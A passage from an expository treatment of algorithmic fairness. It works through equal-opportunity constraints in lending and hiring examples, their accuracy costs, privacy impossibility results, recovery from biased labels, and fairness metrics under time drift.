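| 0.6 | 150 | 90 | 100 people at 0.8 | 50 people at 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 40 | 50 people at 0.7 | 50 people at 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the bank still accepts 250 people in group B, but 205 of them would repay, up from 180. Group B's false negative rate falls from 40% to 31.7%, and its false positive rate from 10% to 6.4%. Nothing changes for group A, so the gap in false negative rates shrinks from 20 percentage points to 11.7.

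Refinement can lower both error rates, whereas moving a threshold lowers one and raises the other. If the number of accepted people stays fixed, the bank can still make its old decisions, but it can also replace an accepted person with a rejected one who is more likely to repay. On average, each swap increases the number of repayers accepted and reduces the number of defaulters accepted by the same amount. Garg, Kim and Reingold prove that for any share of a group accepted, the best threshold rule on a refined score has a true positive rate at least as high as before and a false positive rate no higher. The generalised rates fall too, because refinement increases the variance of the scores. In the example, group B's generalised false negative rate drops from 0.46 to 0.39.

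That is just below group A's limit of 0.40, so the withholding method is now feasible, but the bank would have to withhold 94% of group A's scores. Collecting still more data on group B looks like a better plan.

Refinement also makes equal opportunity less costly for the bank, which now has to accept 185 defaulters in group B instead of 210 to match group A's false negative rate of 20%. Garg, Kim and Reingold prove that refining the scores in both groups can't lower the bank's maximum profit under a given limit on the gap, or increase the smallest gap it can achieve at a given profit.

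These guarantees concern the best available policy for a given goal, so more information doesn't automatically help everyone. If everyone in a group had a score of 0.55, a threshold of 0.5 would accept them all and wrongly reject nobody. A refined score would put some of them below the threshold, including some who would repay. In the rent example, ten people who would repay used to get loans but are now rejected because their score is 0.2. Refining only group A's scores could widen the gap. A score can also be a refinement for the population as a whole and still lose information about one group, which is why the theorem requires refinement within each group.

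The bank can combine two calibrated scores by sorting people into cells according to their pair of scores, then giving everyone in a cell a new score equal to the share of its members who would repay. The new score refines both original scores, provided each cell contains enough people for a reliable estimate. The bank can use the same procedure to add a yes-or-no feature to a score, such as whether someone has ever missed a rent payment.

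What the bank should collect depends on why its score is worse for group B. If the features predict poorly for that group, the bank needs different features. If it has too few past cases from the group, it needs more of them. A model that fits the majority better by fitting the minority worse may only need retraining. A feature can be much more useful for one group than for another. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) reports that, in census data on full-time employees in North Dakota, age was about ten times as useful for predicting income among non-white workers as among white workers.

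Poor data on one group can also do more damage under a fairness constraint than without one. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) compares noise spread over both groups with noise that affects only one. In its example, an unconstrained decision-maker does equally well in both cases, but when only one group's data is noisy, the only rules that satisfy equalized odds are those that ignore the data.

Outcomes may be inherently harder to predict for some groups, in which case no amount of data would close the gap. Garg, Kim and Reingold point out that a bank generally can't confirm this from its data and can only refute it by finding a feature that improves the score.

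## What equal opportunity costs in accuracy

Part of the appeal of equal opportunity, when Hardt and colleagues proposed it, was that it always permits a perfect classifier, whereas demographic parity rules one out whenever base rates differ between groups. But a perfect classifier is possible only if the available features determine each person's outcome. If they don't, equalising false negative rates can make a bank's decisions less accurate, and in some populations no more accurate than giving every applicant the same decision. If the recorded outcomes are wrong, the constraint can make decisions more accurate with respect to the true outcomes.

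### When the features determine the outcome

Pinzón and colleagues note that equal opportunity and maximum accuracy are always compatible in what they call a deterministic population, where any two applicants with the same features and the same group have the same outcome. The Bayes classifier for such a population accepts everyone who would repay and rejects everyone else, so its false negative rate is zero in every group.

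Few real populations are like this. Two applicants with the same income and payment history can have different luck, and the features may be incomplete or contain mistakes. Sometimes identical people must get different outcomes, as when two equally good candidates apply for one job.

The guarantee no longer holds when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose everyone in group 0 has a 49% chance of repaying and everyone in group 1 has a 51% chance. The Bayes classifier rejects all of group 0 and accepts all of group 1, so the false negative rates are 100% and 0%. If the bank instead approved each applicant with a probability equal to their chance of repaying, the rates would still differ by 2 percentage points.

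The Bayes classifier's gap here is the largest possible, but closing it barely reduces accuracy. If the groups are the same size, the Bayes classifier is right 51% of the time, and accepting everyone, which closes the gap, is right 50% of the time. The size of a gap is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost by removing it.

### Equal rates with only trivial accuracy

Pinzón and colleagues give an example in which equal opportunity reduces accuracy more. It has two groups and one yes-or-no feature, such as whether an applicant has a good payment record. With 800 applicants, the numbers are as follows.

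| | Applicants | Would repay | Chance of repaying | Bayes classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, poor record | 300 | 135 | 45% | Rejects |
| Group 0, good record | 100 | 75 | 75% | Accepts |
| Group 1, poor record | 200 | 150 | 75% | Accepts |
| Group 1, good record | 200 | 160 | 80% | Accepts |

Of the 800 applicants, 520 would repay, so the base rate is 65%. A bank that accepted everyone would be right 65% of the time, which is the trivial accuracy. The Bayes classifier correctly accepts 385 repayers and correctly rejects 165 defaulters, so it is right 68.75% of the time. But it rejects none of the 310 repayers in group 1 and 135 of the 210 repayers in group 0, where the false negative rate is 64.3%.

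The bank can equalise the rates by accepting the 300 people it used to reject, which reduces both false negative rates to zero and accuracy to 65%. Alternatively, it could keep its decisions for group 0 and reject 64.3% of the repayers in group 1. Even if it chose whom to reject as carefully as possible, its accuracy would fall to 51.6%.

No compromise between these does better than accepting everyone. Suppose the bank starts by accepting everyone and then raises both false negative rates by 1 percentage point.

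- In group 0, it has to reject 2.1 repayers on average. If it chooses people with poor records, it also rejects 2.57 defaulters, so it gains 0.47 correct decisions.
- In group 1, it has to reject 3.1 repayers. Even among people with poor records, it rejects only 1.03 defaulters along with them, so it loses 2.07 correct decisions.

Each percentage point therefore reduces the bank's correct decisions by 1.6 overall, and later points reduce them by at least as much. The most accurate classifier with equal false negative rates accepts everyone, so it doesn't use payment records.

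Allowing a small gap barely improves accuracy. Pinzón and colleagues prove that if the features can take only finitely many values, the achievable combinations of error rate and gap form a convex polygon, because a bank can reach any point between two classifiers by choosing between them at random. In the example, the best combinations lie on a straight line between accepting everyone and the Bayes classifier. Each 10 points of permitted gap raises the bank's accuracy by 0.58 points, so with a tolerance of 5 points it could be right 65.3% of the time.

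### How general the problem is

The example is one of a large family. Pinzón and colleagues prove that for any set of features with at least two possible values, there is some population in which no classifier with equal false negative rates beats trivial accuracy. They do this by dividing a population into three parts:

- part 1 of group 0, where people have a chance q₁ of repaying, below 1/2
- part 2, the rest of group 0, where the chance is q₂, above 1/2
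- part 3, all of group 1, where the chance is q₃, above 1/2.

Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the parts' shares of the population. The Bayes classifier rejects part 1 and accepts everyone else. Now suppose the bank accepts everyone at first, then rejects a fraction f of the repayers in each group. The change in accuracy is at most

f × [(w₁q₁ + w₂q₂) × (1 − 2q₁)/q₁ − w₃ × (2q₃ − 1)].

The first term is the gain from rejecting people in part 1, who are more likely to default than repay. The second is the loss from rejecting people in group 1, who are more likely to repay. Pinzón and colleagues choose numbers for which

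q₁ + q₃ ≥ 1 and w₃q₁ > w₁q₁ + w₂q₂.

The first condition makes 2q₃ − 1 at least as large as 1 − 2q₁, so each rejection in group 1 loses at least as much as each rejection in part 1 gains. The second condition makes group 1 so large that the bank must reject more people there than in part 1. The loss therefore exceeds the gain for every f, so the bank does best by accepting everyone.

In one population generated at random this way, the Bayes classifier would be right 86.5% of the time, and the best classifier with equal opportunity would be right 80.6% of the time. The two conditions guarantee the result but aren't necessary for it. The example with 800 applicants fails the second condition.

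The theorem shows that such populations exist but does not show that they are common. Pinzón and colleagues also show that they cannot occur when each group includes some people whose chance of being positive is above 1/2 and some whose chance is below 1/2. In that case, a classifier can satisfy equal opportunity and beat trivial accuracy.

To see why, suppose accepting everyone is the best constant classifier. The bank can reject a few people in each group whose chance of repaying is below 1/2, in numbers that keep the false negative rates equal. Each rejection is more likely to be right than wrong, so accuracy rises. If rejecting everyone is the best constant classifier, the bank can instead accept a few people whose chance is above 1/2. The same reasoning applies to a lender whose costs put its threshold at a value other than 1/2, with expected cost in place of accuracy.

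The bank with the five-value score meets the condition because both of its groups have scores on each side of 0.5. Its most accurate rule that satisfies equal opportunity is right 78.9% of the time, compared with 80.5% for the Bayes classifier and 55% for the best constant classifier. The example with 800 applicants fails the condition because nobody in group 1 has less than a 75% chance of repaying.

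Meeting the condition guarantees that accuracy will beat the trivial level, but possibly by very little. Suppose 10 of the 200 people in group 1 with poor records have only a 40% chance of repaying, and the total number of repayers stays the same. The condition now holds, but the best classifier with equal opportunity is still right only 65.3% of the time, compared with 69% for the Bayes classifier.

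Pinzón and colleagues leave open whether equal opportunity can reduce accuracy to the trivial level only in populations that are already unfair in some sense. In their example, group 0 is less likely to repay than group 1, whatever the payment record. If past mistreatment caused that difference, the loss of accuracy might be better seen as a measure of the injustice than as a reason not to correct it.

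### Adding differential privacy

Researchers first proved a result of this kind for algorithms that must also protect the privacy of the people in their training data. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one person's record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* that no such algorithm can guarantee exactly equal false negative rates and also be more accurate than a constant classifier, even with access to the whole population's distribution.

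Their proof had a gap. It relied on a population in which a certain classifier was supposed to violate equal opportunity, but the classifier satisfied it, with a true positive rate of 100% in both groups. Sushant Agarwal (2020), in *Trade-Offs between Fairness, Interpretability, and Privacy in Machine Learning*, proved the claim differently and extended it to approximate fairness. A shorter version, *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, explains the error and gives the new proof.

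The new proof starts with a classifier h that the private algorithm sometimes produces from one database. Privacy requires the probability of producing h from that database to be at most e^ε times the probability of producing it from any neighbouring database, so the second probability can't be zero. A chain of small changes can turn any database into any other, so the algorithm sometimes produces h whatever data it receives. If the algorithm guarantees fair classifiers, h must be fair in every possible population.

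Only constant classifiers pass that test. If h isn't constant, it accepts someone in one group and rejects someone in the other. If everyone in a population has the same features as one of these two people, and some people of each type are truly positive, then the false negative rate of h is 0% in one group and 100% in the other.

A weaker privacy guarantee doesn't help, because the argument holds for every finite ε. A larger tolerance for unequal rates doesn't help either, unless it allows a gap of 100 percentage points. But the theorem's fairness requirement is very strict, since every classifier the algorithm could produce must be fair in every population it could encounter. Pinzón and colleagues' theorem has no such requirement and no privacy constraint, but it applies only to particular populations.

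Relaxing either privacy or the fairness guarantee makes useful classifiers possible. Cummings and colleagues showed that a private algorithm can learn an accurate classifier that is approximately fair with high probability. Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2018), in *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, designed two algorithms for equalized odds under approximate privacy, which allows the privacy guarantee to fail with a small probability δ. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) points out that these algorithms don't contradict the impossibility result, which concerns pure privacy (δ = 0). When δ is positive, an output can have zero probability on one database and a small positive probability on its neighbour, so the first step of the impossibility proof fails.

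One of the algorithms is a private version of Hardt and colleagues' post-processing method, and it requires each new person's group as an input. Jagielski and colleagues found that the trade-offs between privacy, fairness and accuracy can be milder when decision-makers are allowed to use people's group membership.

*Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (Yaghini, Menart and colleagues, 2025) presents a more general method, which can also limit differences in false negative rates. At each training step, the algorithm counts the model's predictions in each group, adds random noise to the counts and uses the noisy counts to adjust both the model and the penalties for unequal rates. The method allows a gap between groups, up to a limit the developer sets in advance, because exact equality is generally impossible under differential privacy. On standard benchmarks,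 it achieved better combinations of accuracy, fairness and privacy than the best earlier method.

Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, describes a three-way trade-off between privacy, usefulness and fairness, and examines its effects on minority groups. Noise added for privacy distorts estimates more in small groups. Suppose an algorithm changes each count by 10 on average, which is typical when ε is 0.1. An error of 10 in the number of false negatives shifts the estimated false negative rate by about 0.3 percentage points in a group with 3,000 truly positive people, but by about 33 points in a group with 30.

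### When the recorded outcomes are biased

So far, accuracy has meant agreement with the truth, but developers usually measure it against recorded outcomes, which can be wrong more often for one group than another. Blum and Stangl (2019) showed in *Recovering from Biased Data* that when a classifier is trained on such outcomes, an equal opportunity constraint can make it agree with the truth more often.

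They consider a large group A and a disadvantaged group B. The best classifier accepts the same share of each group and is wrong about each person with the same probability η, so the groups have the same true base rate. The training data for group A are correct, but the data for group B may be biased in two ways. Under-representation removes some people from the data, possibly more of those who are truly positive. Labelling bias records some truly positive people as negative.

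Suppose an employer wants to predict who would be good at a job, and half of the applicants in each group have strong CVs. In both groups, 80% of applicants with strong CVs would be good at the job, compared with 20% of those with weak ones. Past managers recognised the good workers in group A but only half of those in group B.

| | Applicants | Truly good | Recorded as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, strong CV | 1,500 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
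| Group A, weak CV | 1,500 | 300 | 300 |
| Group B, strong CV | 500 | 400 | 200 |
| Group B, weak CV | 500 | 100 | 50 |

According to the records, only 40% of people in group B with strong CVs are good workers. A classifier trained for accuracy alone will therefore reject all of group B. Under an equal opportunity constraint, it can do that only if it also rejects everyone in group A, which would cause many errors because group A is larger. The most accurate rule that satisfies the constraint is to accept people with strong CVs from both groups.

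| Rule | Wrong decisions according to the records | Wrong decisions in truth |
|---|---|---|
| Accept strong CVs from group A only | 850 | 1,100 |
| Accept strong CVs from both groups | 950 | 800 |

The constraint appears to reduce accuracy from 78.75% to 76.25% when measured against the recorded labels, but it raises accuracy against the true labels from 72.5% to 80%, the best possible with these features.

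The constraint works because the managers overlooked good workers in group B equally often whether their CVs were strong or weak, so the 250 they did recognise are a representative sample of the 500. Accepting strong CVs gives a true positive rate of 200/250 = 80% among them, which matches both the real rate in group B and the rate in group A.

Equalized odds would not have helped, because it would rule out the best classifier. The managers recorded so many good workers in group B as bad that accepting strong CVs appears to give a false positive rate of 300/750 = 40% in group B, compared with 20% in group A. Demographic parity fails when good workers from group B are missing from the data, because the best classifier then accepts a smaller share of the remaining people in group B.

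Another remedy is to give more weight to the positive examples from group B until both groups appear to have the same base rate. Blum and Stangl show that this works against either kind of bias alone, but can fail when both are present. Suppose a quarter of group B is truly positive, half of these people are wrongly recorded as negative, and two thirds of the truly negative people are missing from the data. Then a quarter of the people left in the data are recorded as positive, so the base rate looks correct and the method changes nothing.

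### Conditions for recovering the best classifier

Let r be group B's share of the population. Let β₊ and β₋ be the fractions of its truly positive and truly negative people who remain in the data, and let ν be the chance that the records mislabel a truly positive person who remains. With enough data, training with an equal opportunity constraint recovers the best classifier if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0 and

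(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

In the hiring example, r is 1/4, η is 0.2, ν is 0.5 and nobody is missing, so the left-hand sides are 0.40 and 0.65. If the first condition's left-hand side is negative, the training process rejects everyone in both groups, and if the second condition's is negative, it accepts everyone.

The first term in each condition comes from group A, whose correct data keep the classifier accurate. Recovery is therefore easiest when group B is small and the features are informative. If group B makes up at most a quarter of the population and η is below 1/3, the conditions hold however severe the two biases are, as long as the data contain some correctly labelled positives and negatives from group B.

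Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, proved that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in Blum and Stangl's setting. They also showed that the conditions still guarantee recovery when the error rate varies from person to person, as long as it never exceeds η and the groups have equal base rates. Other versions of the result cover classifiers that can decline to decide some cases, and restricted sets of models whose best member is fair and robust.

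All these results need the best classifier to satisfy equal opportunity in truth, and the biased data must not hide this. Other kinds of error can break the second requirement. Sharma and Deshpande show that if the records label some truly negative people as positive, then the true positive rate measured in the records is

(share of recorded positives who are truly positive) × true positive rate + (share who are truly negative) × false positive rate.

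Suppose the managers recognised every good worker in group B but also recorded 100 of the 500 bad ones as good, regardless of their CVs. Accepting strong CVs would still have a true positive rate of 80% in group B, but the rate calculated from the records would be (500/600) × 80% + (100/600) × 20% = 70%. The recorded rate in group A would be 80%, so the constraint would now rule out the best classifier because of a gap that exists only in the records.

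Mistakes that depend on the features cause a similar problem. If managers overlooked good workers in group B mainly when their CVs were weak, the good workers they recognised would have stronger CVs on average than all the good workers in that group, and accepting strong CVs would appear to favour group B. This is plausible in medicine, where doctors might be most likely to miss a disease in patients with unusual symptoms.

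The assumption of equal base rates may be the hardest to justify. Blum and Stangl accept that it may be unrealistic in many settings, but point to evidence that some groups with very different arrest rates for a crime commit it at similar rates. In the hiring example, an employer can't tell from the records alone whether managers overlooked half of the good workers in group B or whether only 250 people in that group would be good at the job. The constraint prevents 300 wrong decisions in the first case but causes 100 in the second. To tell which case applies, the employer would need other evidence, such as a trial in which it hires some people from group B whom it would normally reject.

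### Costs measured in practice

The impossibility results show how bad the trade-off can be. The most influential evidence that it is often small came from Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They examined four problems in which an organisation could help only a limited number of people or projects:

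- choosing 500 people in Johnson County, Kansas, for mental health outreach because they were at risk of returning to jail
- deciding which apartment buildings in San Jose, California, to inspect for serious safety violations
- finding the 10,000 students in San Salvador at greatest risk of dropping out, from annual cohorts of about 300,000
- identifying 1,000 school projects on the crowdfunding site DonorsChoose that might not reach their funding goal.

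In each case, those selected get help, and a false negative is a person or project in need that is not selected. Rodolfa and colleagues measured usefulness by precision, the share of those selected who needed help. The number selected was fixed, so a rule with higher precision also had higher accuracy.

The unadjusted models had large gaps in true positive rates between groups. In the mental health problem, white people in need were about 50% more likely than non-white people in need to be on the list. Rodolfa and colleagues then set a separate threshold for each group to equalise the rates, choosing the thresholds on one period's data and testing them on later data. Average precision changed by less than 1 percentage point in all four problems, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

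The adjustment also worked well over time in the mental health task. Before the adjustment, the true positive rate was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people, and afterwards the two rates were nearly equal. Results varied more for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of each cohort. A more complex method that chose the best model separately for each group equalised their rates less well, probably because it overfitted the small sample.

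These losses are small partly because, when all groups share a cutoff on a calibrated score, the last person selected from one group and the first person left out of another have almost the same chance of needing help. Swapping them barely reduces accuracy. Later swaps involve people whose chances differ more, so the total loss grows roughly with the square of the adjustment if scores are spread smoothly around the cutoff. Halving a gap might then reduce accuracy only a quarter as much as closing it. In Pinzón and colleagues' example, by contrast, nobody in group 1 is near the cutoff, so even the first change there reduces accuracy substantially.

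Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that selecting few people also helped keep the loss of accuracy small. The cutoff is then high, and many people on either side of it are truly in need, so a small change in a group's threshold can change its true positive rate considerably. They expect larger losses where organisations can help more people, or where the features predict need much less well for some groups than for others. Their results are good evidence about programmes with scarce places, but weaker evidence about a lender that will accept anyone likely enough to repay.

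Some newer experiments also reduced unfairness with little or no increase in error. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) reports results for classifiers trained with a penalty for unequal true positive rates. With the best penalty setting, a support vector machine's gap in true positive rates fell from 12.7 percentage points to 0.15, while its cost-sensitive risk (an average error that weights one kind of mistake more heavily) barely changed, from 0.0401 to 0.0399. A logistic regression model reached a gap of 0.5 points with its risk still close to the original level. But a stronger penalty noticeably increased the logistic model's risk, so these results depended on choosing the right penalty strength.

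In the lending studies described earlier, equal opportunity raised one lender's loss by about 3% and cost another 7.2% of its maximum profit.

These studies measure the loss of accuracy in different ways, so there is no single typical figure. A loss that looks small on average can also be concentrated in one group, as when the bank lowers only group B's threshold.

*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, explains when a trade-off is inevitable in theory. If the most accurate model has higher error for one group and nobody can reduce that error, the only way to equalise error is to make predictions worse for the other groups. In practice, researchers have often improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or correcting biases in the data they had. A trade-off measured with existing features may therefore disappear with better ones.

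### The No-Free-Fairness theorems

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) argues that trade-offs are much more widespread than Pinzón and colleagues' specially constructed examples suggest. Its theorems take any measure of harm or error and compare groups by the ratio of their averages on that measure.

The first theorem concerns a group for which even the best possible rule makes some errors. Let c be the lowest average cost achievable in that group, and let ε be the average cost for everyone else divided by the average cost in the group. If ε is at most 1, then

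overall cost ≥ ε × c.

If the costs are equal, ε is 1 and the overall cost is at least c, however easy the other groups are to predict. For the bank with the five-value score, the lowest achievable error rates are 20% in group A and 19% in group B. Equal error rates would therefore require at least 400 wrong decisions among the 2,000 applicants, compared with 390 for the Bayes classifier. The theorem applies to almost any realistic task, but the trade-off it guarantees may be very small.

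The theorem also has little bearing on equal opportunity. Than lists false negative rates among the measures that the framework covers, but a bank can reduce its false negatives to zero by accepting everyone. The lowest achievable cost is then zero in every group, so the theorem's condition fails. The cost function that Than proposes for false negatives also averages over everyone in a group, not only those who are truly positive. It therefore equals the false negative rate multiplied by the base rate, and equalising it would not equalise the false negative rates when base rates differ.

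Than's second theorem covers tasks where a perfect rule exists but the algorithm has to learn from a limited sample. Than proves that for any learning algorithm, there is some population in which the expected cost ratio, with a floor on the denominator to prevent division by very small numbers, is at least 1/4. This shows that no algorithm can avoid errors in every possible population. Than interprets the result as unavoidable disparity, but it doesn't show that the errors must be unequal, because equal costs above the floor give a ratio of 1, which also satisfies the bound.

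Than also concludes that strict fairness can require exponentially more data, because raising the floor raises a lower bound on the algorithm's worst-case error. However, that error doesn't depend on the floor, and the bound applies to all algorithms, including those with no fairness constraint. The bound therefore isn't evidence that fairness requires more data.

The third theorem replaces the best possible rule with the best one in a restricted class of models. If no model in the class predicts well for some group, equalising costs across groups raises the overall cost to at least the lowest that group can reach, however much data the developer has. This matters for anyone trying to equalise overall error rates with a simple model. For false negative rates alone, the theorem has the same exception as the first, because most classes include a model that accepts everyone. Woodworth and colleagues'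 linear models, which could do no better than guessing after correction, are more direct evidence that equal opportunity can greatly reduce accuracy when the model is poorly chosen.

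## Defining equal false negative rates for a classifier that changes over time

A bank that retrains its classifier every month uses twelve classifiers in a year. To check equal opportunity, it could compare the groups' false negative rates for each classifier separately, or compare them once over the whole year's decisions. The two methods can give very different results. The population can also change while the classifier stays the same, which changes some fairness measures but not others.

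### Per-round and cumulative parity

Divide time into rounds, which can be months, days or single decisions. Let f(g, t) be the false negative rate in group g of the classifier in use in round t. Per-round parity requires

f(A, t) = f(B, t) for every round t.

*Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) requires only that the gap between groups stay within a limit γ in every round, with high probability. The rates describe the whole population that applicants come from, so the definition works even if only one person applies in each round. It also permits random choices. Suppose a lender tosses a coin for each applicant to choose between a rule that accepts all women and no men and a rule that does the reverse. Each rule alone has the largest possible gap, but the lender satisfies per-round parity because every creditworthy applicant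 has a 50% chance of a loan.

Cumulative parity compares the groups over the whole history of decisions. If n(g, t) is the number of truly positive people from group g who arrive in round t, the group's cumulative false negative rate is

F(g) = [sum over t of n(g, t) × f(g, t)] / [sum over t of n(g, t)],

and cumulative parity requires F(A) = F(B). Blum and colleagues use this definition and apply it only when both groups include many truly positive people. They chose it partly because they didn't want to penalise a learner for a few early mistakes. Iosifidis, Zhang and Ntoutsi (2021), in *Online Fairness-Aware Learning with Imbalanced Data Streams*, count actual wrongful rejections instead of the chance of one, which makes little difference over a long history.

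Under per-round parity, creditworthy applicants from groups A and B who apply in the same round have the same chance of a loan, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Cumulative parity equalises only the groups' overall false negative rates, so the bank can favour one group this month and the other next month. Suppose 50 people who would repay apply from each group in each of two months. If the bank rejects 20% of those in group A and 60% of those in group B in the first month, then swaps the rates in the second, both cumulative rates are 40%. But in each month, creditworthy applicants from one group were three times as likely to be rejected as those from the other.

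Iosifidis and colleagues defend the cumulative definition by arguing that gaps too small to notice at any one moment can add up. They cite research on college-educated workers in which the pay gap between black and white people was small at hiring and grew over the years. The analogy is imperfect, because a gap of 2 percentage points in every round usually remains a gap of about 2 points in the cumulative rates. The number of people wrongly rejected does grow, and perhaps the consequences for them do too.

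### Fair classifiers with an unequal record

Suppose a bank uses a strict classifier in the first month, which wrongly rejects 60% of the applicants who would repay in both group A and group B. In the second month it uses a lenient classifier, which wrongly rejects 20% of them in both groups. Most of the group A applicants who would repay apply in the first month, and most of those in group B apply in the second.

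| | Group A: would repay | Group A: wrongly rejected | Group B: would repay | Group B: wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month one, strict classifier | 80 | 48 | 20 | 12 |
| Month two, lenient classifier | 20 | 4 | 80 | 16 |
| Both months | 100 | 52 | 100 | 28 |

Both classifiers satisfy equal opportunity exactly, but the cumulative false negative rates are 52% and 28%.

The reason is that a cumulative rate is a weighted average of the per-round rates. Each round's weight w(g, t) is the share of the group's truly positive people who arrive in that round. When per-round parity holds, both groups have the same rate f(t) in each round, and the cumulative gap is

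F(A) − F(B) = sum over t of [w(A, t) − w(B, t)] × f(t).

With two rounds, this is the difference between the groups' first-round weights multiplied by the difference between the two classifiers' rates: (0.8 − 0.2) × (60% − 20%) = 24 percentage points. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every part of a dataset changes when the parts are combined. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with departments instead of months, in which a university seems unfair overall because men and women apply to different departments, although each department treats them equally.

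Per-round parity guarantees cumulative parity if the shared false negative rate never changes, or if each round includes the same fraction of one group's truly positive people as of the other's. Otherwise, the cumulative rates match only by coincidence. Conversely, cumulative parity guarantees per-round parity if it holds after every round and each round includes the same fraction of both groups' truly positive people.

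A bank can repair an unequal record only by treating later applicants unequally. Iosifidis and colleagues calculate how many more truly positive people from the disadvantaged group would have had to be accepted to restore parity:

(the group's truly positive people) × (the other group's true positive rate) − (the group's truly positive people already accepted).

After month two, this is 100 × 72% − 48 = 24 people from group A. If 100 repayers from each group apply in month three, the bank could bring both groups' cumulative false negative rates to 34% by rejecting 16 from group A and 40 from group B. A repayer in group B would then be two and a half times as likely to be rejected as one in group A, because of earlier decisions about other people.

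Iosifidis and colleagues built a classifier, FABBOO, that makes such corrections automatically by lowering the disadvantaged group's threshold when the cumulative gap grows too large. They compared it with a short-term version that corrects only the gap in the latest 1,000 cases. Across nine datasets, the cumulative gap in acceptance rates averaged 0.7 percentage points for FABBOO and 5.2 points for the short-term version. These figures concern demographic parity, but the same reasoning applies to false negative rates. The researchers had shuffled six of the datasets, so the groups arrived in nearly the same proportions throughout, and equal acceptance rates in every chunk would have produced equal cumulative rates. In those six datasets, the short-term version must therefore have failed to equalise acceptance rates even within chunks. The comparison is better evidence that the short-term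 version corrected gaps badly than that the cumulative definition is preferable.

Cumulative rates also change slowly after a new problem arises if the history is long. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness* that the average of t outcomes can differ from the average of the first t − 1 by at most 1/t. Suppose a bank's false negative rates are equal after 10,000 repayers from each group, and it then adopts a classifier whose false negative rate is 20 points higher for group B. After another 500 repayers from each group, the cumulative gap is still less than 1 point.

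### When only base rates change

A bank's fairness measures can drift even if it never updates its classifier. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, studied the case where the base rate changes in one or more groups, but people with the same true outcome in the same group continue to have the same mix of features. They proved that a fixed classifier's false negative and false positive rates then stay the same in every group, so a classifier that satisfied equal opportunity before the change still does.

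A fixed classifier's decision depends only on a person's features and group. If repayers in group B have the same mix of features as before, the classifier accepts the same share of them, even if their number changes. The same applies to defaulters.

Demographic parity and predictive parity have no such protection, because both depend on how many repayers there are. For a group with base rate p,

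share accepted = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR),

positive predictive value = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR],

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Take the bank's original classifier, which misses 40% of group B's repayers and accepts 10% of its defaulters. Suppose the group's base rate rises from 30% to 50%. The middle column below shows the result if Asiaee and Aryan's assumption holds. The last column shows a different way to reach the same base rate, in which 200 of the group's lowest-scoring defaulters become able to repay, perhaps because a large employer opens nearby, while nobody's recorded features change.

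| Group B, 1,000 applicants | Before | After: same features for each outcome | After: 200 low scorers now repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Repayers accepted | 180 of 300 | 300 of 500 | 180 of 500 |
| Defaulters accepted | 70 of 700 | 50 of 500 | 70 of 500 |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 64% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Share accepted | 25% | 35% | 25% |
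| Positive predictive value | 72% | 85.7% | 72% |

In the middle column, the false negative rate stays at 40% while the positive predictive value rises from 72% to 85.7%. This happens to equal group A's value, so the bank now satisfies predictive parity without changing its rule. The difference between the groups' acceptance rates also shrinks, from 31 points to 21. Drift can just as easily move a classifier away from parity. Asiaee and Aryan prove that if a classifier is better than chance in both groups and satisfies demographic parity, a change in base rates will break that parity unless the changes in the two groups offset each other exactly. For the bank's classifier, only a 5-point rise in group A's base rate would offset a 6-point rise in group B's.

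The last column shows the opposite pattern: acceptance rates and predictive values stay the same, but the false negative rate rises to 64% because the new repayers still have features like those of defaulters. Whether false negative rates stay the same when the base rate changes therefore depends on why it changed. The assumption that they do is plausible for a disease that becomes more common but causes the same symptoms. It is less plausible for loans, since an economic recovery probably helps borderline borrowers more than others.

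A lender can't always tell from applications alone which of the two cases has occurred. If the assumption holds, the lender can use the rise in group B's acceptance rate from 25% to 35% to calculate the new base rate, which is (0.35 − 0.10)/(0.60 − 0.10) = 50%. Asiaee and Aryan use this kind of calculation to estimate a classifier's accuracy before any new outcomes are known. In the last column, though, the acceptance rate is still 25%, so the same calculation would give a base rate of 30% and miss the change.

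In Asiaee and Aryan's simulations, the equalized odds gap stayed at about 0.03 while the demographic parity gap ranged from near zero to over 0.2. They designed the simulated data to satisfy the assumption, so these results confirm the algebra but don't show how often the assumption holds in real populations.

Evidence from American hospitals suggests that the assumption often fails. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, a study of 1.7 million operations, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2013 data from the Department of Veterans Affairs to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then tested them every quarter until 2023. Even without updates, the specificity of all three models (one minus the false positive rate) drifted for both women and men, and the gap between the sexes widened. Neither could have happened if only base rates had changed. The published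 trends provide less information about false negative rates, but the original readmission model's sensitivity (one minus the false negative rate) improved over the period.

### How updates move the rates

Asiaee and Aryan's guarantee covers only a fixed classifier. A bank that notices the change in group B's base rate has good reason to update its scores, and doing so changes who gets a loan. Under their assumption, the correction multiplies each person's odds of repaying by

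(new base-rate odds) / (old base-rate odds).

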